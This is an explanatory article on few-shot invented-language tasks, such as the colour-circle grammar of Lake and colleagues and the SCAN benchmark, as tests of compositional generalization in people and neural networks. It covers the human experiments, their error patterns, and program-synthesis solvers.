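# Few-shot tasks in invented languages as tests of compositional skill

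## What the task looks like and what it tries to separate

Few-shot tasks in invented languages test compositional skill, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. A person or computer model sees about a dozen phrases of made-up words, each paired with its meaning, a row of coloured circles. The learner then has to produce the circles for new phrases. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) introduced the design in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* to test people and neural networks on the same problem. Researchers have since tried it on program-writing solvers, specially trained small networks and general language models.

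A miniature version needs only five examples:

- dax → RED
- wif → GREEN
- zup → YELLOW
- dax fep → RED RED RED
- wif fep → GREEN GREEN GREEN

What is "zup fep"? The answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW.

All four words are pseudowords, invented words that should carry no meaning before the task begins. "Dax", "wif" and "zup" are primitives, which each stand for one output symbol. "Fep" is a function word, in the mathematical sense of "function". It has no colour of its own and transforms the output of the word before it, here by repeating it three times. The five lines above are the study examples, and "zup fep" is the query. "Zup" is a held-out primitive because it appears only on its own in the study examples but inside a longer phrase in the query.

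Behind the examples lies an interpretation grammar, a list of rewrite rules that the learner never sees. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, write such rules with double brackets, which mean "the output of". If *u* stands for any single primitive, the query needs two rules:

⟦zup⟧ → YELLOW

⟦*u* fep⟧ → ⟦*u*⟧ ⟦*u*⟧ ⟦*u*⟧

The second rule turns ⟦zup fep⟧ into ⟦zup⟧ ⟦zup⟧ ⟦zup⟧, and the first rule then turns each of these into YELLOW. Rewriting stops when only colours remain. Scoring is usually by exact match, so YELLOW YELLOW scores zero.

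The learner needs two examples of "fep" here. With "dax fep" alone, a learner could suppose that "fep" is an ordinary word for RED RED, and would then answer YELLOW RED RED. The second example, "wif fep", rules out that reading. In the full experiment, which has three function words, Lake and colleagues likewise gave people two examples of each one before testing it.

To answer correctly, a learner must know the words (zup is YELLOW), infer the rule for "fep" from its examples, and combine the two by applying the rule to a word that "fep" has never accompanied. Combining gets harder when a phrase holds several function words. Suppose "lug" is BLUE and "kiki" reverses the order of its two sides. Then "zup fep kiki lug" is BLUE YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW, and a learner can know both rules and still lose track of what each one applies to. Wrong answers often hint at which ability failed. If the phrase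 is "zup fep", YELLOW YELLOW suggests a faulty rule, and GREEN GREEN GREEN suggests a forgotten word. Right answers are harder to interpret, because a learner may have reached them in some other way.

### Why the words are invented

The most obvious alternative to compositional skill is memory. Someone who hears the English command "jump twice" and jumps two times may have applied a rule for "twice" to the verb "jump", or may remember the whole phrase from hearing it many times before. The behaviour would look the same in both cases, so researchers use invented words to rule out memory.

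The problem is acute for pretrained language models, which have already processed a large body of text before the test. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, examined it with COGS, a benchmark in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. In COGS, the word "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. This control works for a network that learns from COGS alone, but it almost certainly fails for T5, which was pretrained on about a trillion tokens of web text that would include "hedgehog" as an object. Kim and colleagues replaced such words with strings like "bahufowu", after checking that the strings did not occur in the pretraining text, and T5's accuracy fell from about 83% to between 64% and 69%. *The Validity of Evaluation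 Results* (2023) confirmed that pretrained models dropped sharply in accuracy when unseen words replaced familiar ones, while models without pretraining did not.

The loss of what the model already knew about words like "hedgehog" may not explain the whole drop. Kim and colleagues also tested the invented strings in the same grammatical position as in training, so the model didn't have to use them in a new way. T5 scored 70% to 78% there, against 97% for the original words, which was no better than its 74% to 80% in new positions. Much of the difficulty evidently lay in handling an unfamiliar string at all. In a second experiment, they gave each invented word a new entry in the model's vocabulary. The best version scored 79% in the familiar position and 37% in new ones, a gap that does point to a failure of combination. Invented words thus remove one confound but may add another, so researchers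 need a control that tests the words in familiar positions before they can attribute a low score to poor compositional skill.

### The argument from systematicity

Interest in combination as such goes back to an attack on neural networks as theories of the mind, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). It began from the observation that linguistic ability is systematic: anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising a gigantic phrase book could know one sentence without the other. People do know words in this piecemeal way (they can know "cat" and not "deciduous conifer"), but they don't understand sentences that way. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained the difference by structure. If a thought consists of parts in an arrangement, then a mind that can form one arrangement has what it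 needs to form the other. If a network instead stores each thought as a separate node, nothing in its design rules out a "punctate" mind, one with isolated abilities and arbitrary gaps between them. They granted that an engineer could always build networks with both nodes, but they wanted a mechanism that explains why minds have to be systematic, and a decision to build only systematic networks does not supply one.

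Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the distinction with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries would handle this language without error, but it would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences and never just three. Scores on the colour task are evidence about behaviour, so even a perfect score does not answer this part of the 1988 challenge. According to Lake and Baroni, critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn have mostly argued either that human thought is less rule-like than the argument assumes or that networks with more sophisticated architectures can be systematic. Experiments can provide evidence about both claims.

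### SCAN and the "add jump" split

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the dispute into a benchmark, SCAN, for the networks of the time. SCAN consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The commands use only 13 words, and the sequences use only 6 actions. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which process a command word by word, compress it into a list of numbers and then generate the actions one at a time. The networks were trained on SCAN alone, for 100,000 presentations, so earlier exposure to English played no part. Lake and Baroni varied which commands they kept out of training.

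In the "add jump" split, the training set contains "jump" by itself and every command built from the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". The test set contains the commands that combine "jump" with other words. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs, and the best got 1.2% of these commands right. When they held out a random fifth of all commands instead, the top network scored 99.8%.

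The networks scored about 90% on the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump", and the contrast helps to explain the failure. LTURN also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so it appeared in varied contexts during training, while JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". Inside a trained network, the commands most similar to "run" were "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The closest command to "jump" was "run", at 0.15, so the network had in effect not grouped "jump" with the other verbs.

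Lake and Baroni conceded that the split might give the learner too little information, since nothing in training shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. So they added some combined "jump" commands to the training set. Adding eight raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding thirty-two raised it to 88.4%. A learner that had extracted a rule for "twice" ought to improve all at once, so the gradual climb looks more like accumulating cases.

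A more serious objection came from Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*. They suggested that "add jump" mainly tests how quickly a network can form a useful representation of a new word, which is arguably a different matter from composition. So they held out combinations of words that the network had already practised at length. In SCAN, "around right" means turning right and performing the action, four times over. One of their training sets contained "walk right", "jump around left" and the like, but no verb with "around right". They used the design that Lake and Baroni had found best overall, which allows the scores to stand side by side:

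| Commands kept out of training | Relevant commands left in training | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| a random 20% | the other 80% | 99.7% | Lake and Baroni |
| those with more than 22 actions | all shorter ones | 13.8% | Lake and Baroni |
| combinations with "turn left" | "turn left" alone | 90.0% | Lake and Baroni |
| combinations with "jump" | "jump" alone | 0.08% | Lake and Baroni |
| "jump around right" | "walk around right", "jump around left" | 98.4% | Loula and colleagues |
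| any verb with "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.6% | Loula and colleagues |
| any verb directly with "right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | 23.5% | Loula and colleagues |
| any verb with "around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | 2.5% | Loula and colleagues |

The network could transfer "around right" from one verb to another, but it could hardly ever build the phrase from "around" and "right", even though it had seen both words in hundreds of commands. So these networks' trouble was not limited to new words. The low score on long action sequences concerns a different property, productivity, which is the ability to go beyond the length or depth of anything seen before, and a learner can be systematic without having it.

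*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply to SCAN, argued that the benchmark does not necessarily test strong generalization. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, later raised a similar worry about COGS, where models mostly solve one task and fail completely at another, and traced the difference to the tasks themselves. The original SCAN scores are also out of date. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that many models built on the transformer, the network design that largely replaced recurrent networks in language processing, have reached high accuracy on datasets of this type. In 2023, Lake and Baroni themselves reduced the error on "add jump" to 0.22% with a different training method.

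### From English commands to a new language

Lake and Baroni suspected that people would find SCAN's "add jump" test easy, but they had not tested anyone. SCAN was poorly suited to testing people because any English speaker already knows what "twice" does to a verb. Lake and colleagues made this point about the classic thought experiments in general, arguing that we rely on our English when we find it obvious what "photobombing twice" means. The amount of training was another obstacle, since a volunteer in an online experiment cannot go through the 100,000 presentations that a network can.

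The few-shot version deals with both by replacing English with pseudowords and the thousands of training pairs with fourteen study examples. "Zup" plays the role of "jump", appearing alone during study and in combination at test. Lake and colleagues also discouraged word-by-word translation by choosing function words that don't translate easily into a single English modifier and phrase orders that would be unnatural in English. They shuffled the pairing of words with colours and functions for each participant. People gave the exact answer about 80% of the time. Recurrent networks of the kind that had done best on SCAN, trained on the same fourteen examples, never got above 2.5%.

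That comparison is less even than it looks. The networks started with random weights, whereas the people had a lifetime of experience with language, counting and reversing things. People were therefore already familiar with the operations, even though the invented words made the phrases new to them.

### The difference from artificial grammar learning

Psychologists used invented languages long before this, most often in artificial grammar learning, a method that dates back to Arthur Reber's work in the 1960s. In this method, a grammar sorts strings into legal and illegal ones, and the strings have no meanings. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, define a language in this tradition as a set of legal strings over some alphabet, for example AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on. In the experiments of *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network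 architectures with human behavior*, 56 people looked at strings of letters and pressed one of two keys to classify each as correct or wrong.

This tradition has its own version of the "jump twice" problem. A person may accept a string because it obeys the rules, because it resembles a remembered example, or because its neighbouring letters have often appeared together. *Does complexity matter?*, a meta-analysis of such studies, describes theories built on each possibility. Experimenters try to distinguish these possibilities through the strings they choose. *Procedural or declarative deficit in adults with developmental dyslexia?* included new grammatical strings made of rare symbol pairs and ungrammatical strings made of common pairs. A person relying on familiar pairs would get little help with the first kind and be misled by the second.

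In the colour task, the learner has never seen the pair "zup fep", so they can't answer from familiarity. They also have to produce a meaning instead of choosing between two keys. A guess between two keys is right half the time, while a guess at three circles from the six colours on screen is right once in 216 attempts, even if the learner knows that the answer has three circles. Mistakes are also more informative. For example, a person who answers "zup fep" with YELLOW BLUE has probably taken "fep" for another colour word.

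## The original experiments with people

Most later versions of the colour task reuse the language that Lake and colleagues taught their volunteers in 2019. The language has seven words, and people answered ten queries in it. Lake and Baroni call its hidden rules the gold interpretation grammar, because they define the correct answers.

### The gold grammar

Each of the four primitives has its own rule:

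⟦dax⟧ → RED, ⟦wif⟧ → GREEN, ⟦lug⟧ → BLUE, ⟦zup⟧ → YELLOW

The three function words have one rule each:

⟦*u* fep⟧ → ⟦*u*⟧ ⟦*u*⟧ ⟦*u*⟧

⟦*u*₁ blicket *u*₂⟧ → ⟦*u*₁⟧ ⟦*u*₂⟧ ⟦*u*₁⟧

⟦*x*₁ kiki *x*₂⟧ → ⟦*x*₂⟧ ⟦*x*₁⟧

As before, *u* stands for any single primitive and *x* for any string of one or more words. So "fep" and "blicket" apply to single colour words, while "kiki" can have a whole phrase on either side. For example, "wif blicket dax" means GREEN RED GREEN, and "dax kiki lug" means BLUE RED.

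A rule applies only if its left-hand side matches everything inside a pair of brackets. With that condition, the longest kind of phrase in the experiment, "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep", takes three steps:

1. Only the "kiki" rule matches the whole phrase, with "zup blicket wif" as *x*₁ and "dax fep" as *x*₂. Swapping them gives ⟦dax fep⟧ ⟦zup blicket wif⟧.
2. The "fep" rule matches the first bracket and the "blicket" rule matches the second. The result is ⟦dax⟧ ⟦dax⟧ ⟦dax⟧ ⟦zup⟧ ⟦wif⟧ ⟦zup⟧.
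3. The rules for the primitives turn this into RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW.

Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, explain why the rule for "fep" cannot apply first. It needs exactly one primitive before "fep", but this phrase has five words there. The rule for "blicket" cannot apply first either, because it allows only one primitive after "blicket" and four words follow. In other grammars, two rules may match the same string, and the one listed earlier then applies. Lake and Baroni note that two rules never match the same string with the phrases in the experiment.

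The formal procedure starts with the whole phrase and breaks it into parts. A person can also start with the parts, working out "dax fep" and "zup blicket wif" separately and applying "kiki" last to swap the two results.

A learner can't know in advance that "kiki" applies last, so some of the study examples have to show it. One of them is "lug kiki wif fep". If "kiki" applies last, "wif fep" becomes GREEN GREEN GREEN, and "kiki" then puts it before BLUE, which gives GREEN GREEN GREEN BLUE. If "fep" applied last, "lug kiki wif" would become GREEN BLUE, and "fep" would then repeat that pair three times. People saw GREEN GREEN GREEN BLUE on the screen, so they could reject the second reading. Two other examples show that "kiki" also applies after "blicket". In one, "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN, but it would be GREEN BLUE RED GREEN if "blicket" applied last.

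The examples still leave part of the grammar open. Someone who decides that "fep" can repeat a phrase of any length, as long as "kiki" applies last, would answer all ten queries correctly. They would depart from the gold grammar only on phrases such as "dax fep fep", for which they would give nine REDs and the gold grammar has no answer. A perfect score therefore shows only that someone's rules agree with the gold ones on the tested phrases.

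### How the experiment ran

Lake and colleagues recruited thirty people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They told participants that the task was to learn a set of commands and their matching outputs. The session lasted 23 minutes on average and had four stages. The first three each taught one function word from two examples, in an order that varied randomly from person to person. The final stage showed all fourteen study examples on the screen together and tested combinations of function words.

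| Stage | Study examples |
|---|---|
| shown in every stage | dax → RED; wif → GREEN; lug → BLUE; zup → YELLOW |
| "fep" | lug fep → BLUE BLUE BLUE; dax fep → RED RED RED |
| "blicket" | lug blicket wif → BLUE GREEN BLUE; wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN |
| "kiki" | lug kiki wif → GREEN BLUE; dax kiki lug → BLUE RED |
| combinations | lug fep kiki wif → GREEN BLUE BLUE BLUE; lug kiki wif fep → GREEN GREEN GREEN BLUE; wif kiki dax blicket lug → RED BLUE RED GREEN; wif blicket dax kiki lug → BLUE GREEN RED GREEN |

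Each stage began with a study phase. The program covered the answer to one example, and the person had to reproduce it from memory or work it out from the other examples. The program then told them whether they were right. They went through the examples with function words until they got all of them right or completed three rounds. They then answered the queries without feedback. The study examples stayed on the screen throughout, so that a poor memory would not lower anyone's score.

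People answered by clicking or dragging coloured circles into a row, which they could rearrange before submitting. The screen offered six colours, two more than the language uses, which made it harder to find a meaning by elimination. Someone who knew only that "dax", "wif" and "lug" are RED, GREEN and BLUE would still have three candidates for "zup". The program drew each person's words and colours from a set of nine pseudowords and six colours, so the tables show only one possible assignment.

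Online volunteers sometimes click through a task without reading it, so Lake and colleagues required people to pass a quiz on the instructions before continuing. They also mixed five catch trials into the queries. Each repeated a study example whose answer was visible on the same screen, so anyone paying attention should have gotten it right. The researchers excluded the five volunteers who missed two or more catch trials. For the other 25 people, they discarded the answers from any stage whose study phase the person had not passed, which removed another 13% of the data.

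"Zup" appears in all ten queries. Lake, in *Human-like compositional generalization through meta-learning*, a set of slides, lists them together with the study examples:

| Query | Correct answer | Study example with the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| zup fep | YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW | dax fep |
| zup blicket lug | YELLOW BLUE YELLOW | lug blicket wif |
| dax blicket zup | RED YELLOW RED | lug blicket wif |
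| zup kiki dax | RED YELLOW | dax kiki lug |
| wif kiki zup | YELLOW GREEN | dax kiki lug |
| zup fep kiki lug | BLUE YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW | lug fep kiki wif |
| wif kiki zup fep | YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW GREEN | lug kiki wif fep |
| lug kiki wif blicket zup | GREEN YELLOW GREEN BLUE | wif kiki dax blicket lug |
| zup blicket wif kiki dax fep | RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW | none |
| zup blicket zup kiki zup fep | YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW | none |

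All queries except "zup fep" differ from every study example by more than one colour word, so people can't answer them by copying an example and changing one colour.

### What people scored

People gave the exact answer 84.3% of the time on the queries with a single function word, 76.0% on the combinations, and 72.5% on the two six-word queries, which are longer than any study example. The 2023 paper by Lake and Baroni covers the same participants, as its data statement confirms, and reports an average of 80.7% over all ten queries.

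| Queries | People counted | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| "fep" alone (1 query) | 25 | 88.0% |
| "blicket" alone (2) | 24 | 83.3% |
| "kiki" alone (2) | 22 | 86.4% |
| combinations in a pattern from the study examples (3) | 20 | 78.3% |
| six-word combinations in a new pattern (2) | 20 | 72.5% |

Blind guessing cannot explain these scores, since even a guesser who knows the answer has two circles would be right only once in 36 attempts, or 2.8% of the time. But someone who knows only the colour words can do much better. For "zup kiki dax", a person who expects one YELLOW and one RED only has to choose between two orders, so they would be right half the time. The score on the "kiki" queries is best compared with that 50%, and at 38 correct answers out of 44 (86.4%), it is still well above it.

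The exclusions raise people's measured accuracy somewhat. With nobody excluded, overall accuracy was 72.0%. If that figure covers all 300 answers (thirty people answering ten queries each), the discarded answers were right nearly half the time, so they can't all have come from people clicking at random. Missing a catch trial is a fairly clear sign of inattention. Failing a study phase is more ambiguous, since it may mean that the person couldn't work out the rule. The researchers dropped the final stage for five of the 25 attentive participants for this reason. The 76.0% accuracy on combinations therefore describes people who had reproduced every combination in the study examples, and is probably higher than a typical volunteer's would be.

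Another concern is that eight of the ten queries follow a pattern that people had already seen. Someone could notice that "lug fep kiki wif" is GREEN BLUE BLUE BLUE and store the template that "A fep kiki B" is B A A A for any words A and B. The template yields the right answer to "zup fep kiki lug" without any knowledge of how "fep" and "kiki" combine in general. Using it still takes some systematicity, since the learner has to put "zup" into a slot where it has never appeared. But the learner would need a separate template for each pattern, and these templates would not help with the six-word queries, which combine "blicket", "kiki" and "fep" in a way that no study example does.

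People's scores fell only from 78.3% to 72.5% on the six-word queries, whereas they should have collapsed if people had relied on templates. This is the best evidence in the experiment that people could combine the rules freely. It also bears on productivity, because these queries have six words, three function words and six circles in the answer, while the longest study examples have five words, two function words and four circles.

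The six-word queries yielded only forty answers, though, and half of them are hard to interpret. The correct answer to "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep" is six YELLOWs, so a person who ignores the reversal and keeps the two halves in their original order still gets it right. Only "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep" has both a new pattern and an answer that depends on the order. According to the response counts in Lake and Baroni's paper, 14 of 20 people got it right. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Even 46% is far above what guessing would achieve, but the sample is too small to make 70% a precise human benchmark.

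### The same examples given to neural networks

For their comparison with recurrent networks, Lake and colleagues tested the best overall design from SCAN, which had two layers of 200 units in both its reading half and its writing half. They also tested a smaller SCAN design with attention, a mechanism that lets the network draw on individual input words while it produces its answer. They trained each network on 10,000 presentations, or about 700 passes through the fourteen examples.

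A network with hundreds of units can easily memorise fourteen phrases, and this might have kept it from learning the rules. To check, the researchers repeatedly halved the number of units until each layer had only three. Average accuracy over five runs with different random starting values never exceeded 2.5% at any size.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni repeated the comparison with a transformer, the newer network design. They gave it an advantage none of their other models had by keeping whichever version from training came closest to the correct answers on the test queries themselves. All ten runs still scored 0%.

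The networks fail because very many mappings from phrases to colours fit all fourteen examples, and most of them give nonsense for "zup fep". Ordinary training rewards a network for reproducing the examples but does little to favour the mapping in which "fep" is a general rule. People had the same fourteen examples, so they must have started with some bias towards the right kind of mapping. Their mistakes offer some clues about what that bias was.

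### The mistakes people made

Some participants wrongly treated every word as a colour word, as in the earlier example of YELLOW BLUE for "zup fep". Lake and colleagues call this assumption the one-to-one bias. They counted an error as one-to-one if the answer had one circle per word and each primitive had its correct colour in the correct place. By this definition, 24.4% of all errors were one-to-one.

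Some people also made the mistake of joining the outputs of the two sides of "kiki" without swapping them, so they answered "zup kiki dax" with YELLOW RED. This happened in 23.3% of the errors on queries that contain "kiki". Lake and colleagues call the preference for keeping outputs in the order of the words "iconic concatenation". The word "iconic" comes from linguistics, where it describes language whose form mirrors its meaning, such as a sentence that mentions events in the order in which they happened.

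These percentages rest on small numbers. Based on the published scores, people gave 217 scored answers, of which 41 were wrong. One-to-one translation therefore accounts for ten errors, and unreversed order accounts for seven of the thirty errors on "kiki" queries. At least 24 of the 41 errors fit neither description, so the two biases, though real patterns in the data, explain fewer than half of the mistakes.

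On the short query "zup kiki dax", three of 22 people were wrong, and two of them gave the unreversed YELLOW RED. On the longer "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep", six of 20 people were wrong, and no two gave the same answer. A shared misunderstanding would lead people to the same wrong answer, as two did on the short query. The varied answers to the long query look more like people losing track partway through, although six answers are too few to be sure.

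Lake and Baroni tested more formally whether the errors were random. They compared models by the log-likelihood each assigned to people's answers, where numbers closer to zero are better. A model that picks colours at random scored −1,926.5. A model that applies the gold grammar but occasionally picks an arbitrary colour scored −538.8. When they also allowed errors from word-by-word translation and swapped arguments, the score improved to −357.2, so these biases help to predict what people get wrong. Some of the improvement was to be expected, however, because Lake and colleagues had identified the biases from the same people's errors. A fairer test needs new people and different problems.

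### Problems with more than one reasonable answer

Lake and colleagues ran two more experiments to study these assumptions directly. In the first, they gave people problems whose examples don't determine the answer. They recruited 28 new volunteers and excluded six who missed a catch trial. The other 22 each worked through fourteen short problems, two of which were catch trials. The program chose new words and colours for each problem. The researchers told participants that there were several reasonable answers and that they should make a reasonable guess.

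Six of the problems tested a third assumption, mutual exclusivity, the expectation that different words have different meanings. In studies of children, when an experimenter shows a child a ball and an unfamiliar object, such as a spatula, and asks for "the zup", the child usually picks the unfamiliar object rather than taking "zup" as a second name for the ball. In the colour version, people learned that "dax" is RED and had to say what "zup" means when the only colours on offer were RED and BLUE. Eighteen of the 22 people answered with a single BLUE, and two more gave some other answer that differed from RED.

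The preference was weaker in other conditions. Lake and Baroni report that 68.2% of answers across all six problems followed mutual exclusivity. Lake and colleagues added up to two counter-examples, which showed that words in this language can share a meaning and so made RED a more plausible answer. They also varied whether people could choose from two colours or six. Both changes made people less likely to give "zup" a meaning of its own.

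It makes sense that counter-examples had this effect, since they are evidence that the assumption is false. The effect of more colours is harder to explain. Lake and colleagues suggest that people were reasoning about the purpose of the experiment. Ruling out RED leaves only BLUE when there are two colours, but when there are six it leaves five candidates and no way to choose among them, so people may have concluded that the experimenter did not intend them to reason by elimination. The researchers did not test this conjecture.

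Three further problems tested the order of outputs. A single word could stand for a row of two or three circles, and people had to guess the output of a phrase that joined words. No example in the experiment showed how to join words, but 93.9% of the answers kept the outputs in the order of the words. This was the most consistent of the preferences.

In the last three problems, every available colour already belonged to a word, so people had to either reuse a colour, which breaks mutual exclusivity, or give the new word a more complex meaning, such as a row of several circles, which breaks the one-to-one assumption. The 66 answers split exactly in half between the two, so neither assumption seems to take priority, at least in problems like these.

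Every person saw all the problems, so early problems could have influenced their answers to later ones. Lake and colleagues reduced this risk by balancing the examples that supported and contradicted mutual exclusivity in the test problems, but they did not do the same for the one-to-one assumption. In their last experiment, they removed the risk by giving people no examples.

### Guessing a language from nothing

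Lake and colleagues recruited thirty people for this experiment and excluded one who admitted to using an outside aid. The other 29 saw seven phrases, such as "fep", "fep fep", "fep wif" and "fep dax kiki", built from five invented words, and guessed the colours for each. In this experiment "fep" and "kiki" had no fixed meanings. All seven phrases were on one page, and people could change earlier answers to keep them consistent.

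Any answer was acceptable, but 17 of the 29 people (58.6%) gave answers that followed all three biases. They gave each word its own colour and listed the colours in the order of the words. For example, a person who chose BLUE for "fep" and GREEN for "wif" would answer BLUE BLUE for "fep fep" and BLUE GREEN for "fep wif".

| Assumption | What counts as following it | People, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
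| one-to-one | each word becomes exactly one circle | 18 (62.1%) |
| iconic concatenation | outputs keep the order of the words | 23 (79.3%) |
| mutual exclusivity | every phrase gets a different answer | 27 (93.1%) |
| all three | | 17 (58.6%) |

For the mutual exclusivity figure, Lake and Baroni counted anyone who gave seven different answers to the seven phrases, which a person could do without giving the words consistent meanings. This definition is looser than the one in the earlier experiment, where the assumption concerned the meanings of single words. In the original 2019 analysis, which used a stricter test, 22 of the 23 people who kept the outputs in order also gave each word its own output.

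Some of the remaining volunteers used a row of several circles for a single word and still combined the rows in order. One person assigned one colour to each letter, so longer words had longer outputs. That language is fully systematic, but its basic units are letters. The colour task rests on the assumption that people will treat whole words as the units, and nearly everyone did.

It is hard to say whether people are born with these assumptions or learn them from experience, because the results fit both views equally well. All the volunteers were adults with years of experience of language, and in most languages they could know, words usually have distinct meanings and word order usually matters. Lake and colleagues left the question to future work. Lake and Baroni later trained a network to imitate the biases as well as the correct answers, so at least a network can acquire them from data.

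### What the assumptions do to the scores

The three assumptions help explain how anyone can learn a language from fourteen examples. A learner who treated "dax fep" as a single label for RED RED RED would have no basis for answering "zup fep". Someone who expects each word to contribute consistently to the meaning will look for what "fep" adds, and can then find it from two examples. Mutual exclusivity also lets people dismiss useless hypotheses early, such as the idea that every phrase means the same thing.

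For function words, the same assumptions are mostly a hindrance. "Fep" has no colour of its own, which violates the one-to-one assumption, and "kiki" reverses the order that people expect. Someone who followed all three assumptions and ignored the examples of function words would get none of the ten queries right. The high human scores therefore show that most people gave up their initial assumptions when the examples contradicted them.

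A person's score also depends partly on how well the language suits their expectations. If "kiki" simply joined its two sides in the original order, a person who answered "zup kiki dax" with YELLOW RED would get the same score whether they had learned the rule from the examples or would have put the colours in that order anyway. The gold grammar mostly avoids this problem because "kiki" reverses the order, but the query with six YELLOWs has the same answer in either order. A person who understood "fep" and "blicket" but never reversed anything would get that query right, along with the three queries that don't contain "kiki", for a total of four out of ten.

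A person can also have evidence of the rule and still answer wrongly. The two people who answered "zup kiki dax" with YELLOW RED had passed the study phase for "kiki" minutes earlier, correctly producing GREEN BLUE for "lug kiki wif" and BLUE RED for "dax kiki lug". Both examples were still on the screen. They may have learned the reversal and then slipped back into the more natural order, or reproduced the two examples from memory without noticing the reversal. Exact-match scoring gives zero in either case, so the score alone cannot distinguish a person who lacks the rule from one who has it and fails to use it.

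## Solvers that write the hidden grammar down

An answer alone may not reveal which rules a learner has. Nye and colleagues built a solver that writes out its rules before answering. A neural network reads the study examples and proposes a complete interpretation grammar. An ordinary computer program, the interpreter, then applies the grammar to each study phrase and checks the result against the correct output. The network keeps proposing grammars until one reproduces every example, and the interpreter uses that grammar to answer the queries.

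### One round on the gold grammar

Suppose the network proposes the gold grammar with a mistake in the rule for "fep". The rule repeats a phrase of any length instead of a single primitive, and it comes before the rule for "kiki" in the list:

⟦*x* fep⟧ → ⟦*x*⟧ ⟦*x*⟧ ⟦*x*⟧

⟦*x*₁ kiki *x*₂⟧ → ⟦*x*₂⟧ ⟦*x*₁⟧

The interpreter tries the rules in order from the top. It produces the correct output for thirteen of the fourteen study examples, including "lug fep kiki wif", which doesn't end in "fep", so the "kiki" rule applies. But in "lug kiki wif fep", the "fep" rule matches first and takes everything before "fep" as *x*. It repeats the output of "lug kiki wif" three times, giving GREEN BLUE GREEN BLUE GREEN BLUE. The correct output is GREEN GREEN GREEN BLUE, so the interpreter rejects the grammar.

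The network doesn't learn from the rejection. It draws another proposal at random, favouring grammars to which it assigns higher probability. It might next propose the same rules with "kiki" above "fep". That grammar reproduces all fourteen study examples, so the search ends, and it also answers all ten queries correctly. The check guarantees only agreement with the study examples, so it accepts this grammar even though it differs from the gold grammar by letting "fep" repeat whole phrases.

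Nye and colleagues allowed thirty seconds per problem, enough for about 1,000 proposals. If none passes, the solver uses the one that reproduced the most examples.

### Training and accuracy

To train the network, Nye and colleagues wrote a meta-grammar, a random procedure that generates interpretation grammars. Each generated grammar had three or four primitives and two to four function words, and the gold grammar falls within these ranges. The network saw 10 to 20 examples from a grammar and had to output that grammar. Training took 12 hours on one graphics card.

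The solver answered 98.75% of the ten queries correctly, compared with 80.7% for people. (One attempt at ten queries can only score a multiple of 10%, so the solver's score must be an average over several attempts.) When Nye and colleagues removed the check and used the grammar that the network built by picking the most likely symbol at each step, accuracy fell to 37.5%. A comparison network that also trained on random grammars, but answered queries directly without writing rules, scored 25%. The solver's network often guessed wrong at first, so much of the solver's accuracy came from using the interpreter to detect wrong guesses.

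The check also helped with grammars larger than any in training:

| Function words in the grammar | Solver with the check | Solver without the check | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 96.0% | 59.5% | 58.5% |
| 9 | 92.0% | 62.5% | 69.0% |
| 11 | 83.5% | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| 13 | 77.5% | 52.5% | 53.0% |

The solver can fail in a different way when it has too few study examples. Several grammars may then reproduce every example but give different answers to the queries, and the solver may stop at the wrong one. More searching cannot fix this, because the examples don't contain enough information to identify the right grammar. With 50 or more examples, the chance of a wrong answer to any query fell below 1%.

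### Number words in real languages

Nye and colleagues also tried the method on number words, where the solver has to turn a phrase such as "ciento treinta y siete" into 137. For each language, they supplied the basic words (such as those for 1 to 20, 100 and 1,000) and thirty random compound numbers. The solver had to work out the rules for numbers up to 99,999,999 from these examples. The network received each word as an arbitrary label, so "treinta" was in effect a pseudoword.

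For this experiment, the researchers looked at English, Spanish and Chinese and designed a new meta-grammar with rules that add and multiply. The solver scored 100% on English and Chinese and 80% on Spanish. On six languages not used in the design, it scored 100% on Japanese, Italian and Korean, 94.5% on Greek, 75.5% on French and 69.5% on Vietnamese. The meta-grammar is designed for numbers built on powers of ten. French departs from this pattern in words such as "quatre-vingt-dix" (literally "four-twenty-ten") for 90, which may explain some of the solver's errors in French.

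### Separate channels for order and meaning

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, kept the rules inside a neural network but changed its design. Their network stores two lists of numbers for every word, one for the word's meaning and one for its effect on order. It uses only the order lists to decide which position in the phrase to look at next, and only the meaning list of the word at that position to choose a colour. For "zup fep", the network should use the order lists to select the first word three times and then stop. Each time, it uses the meaning list for "zup" to produce YELLOW.

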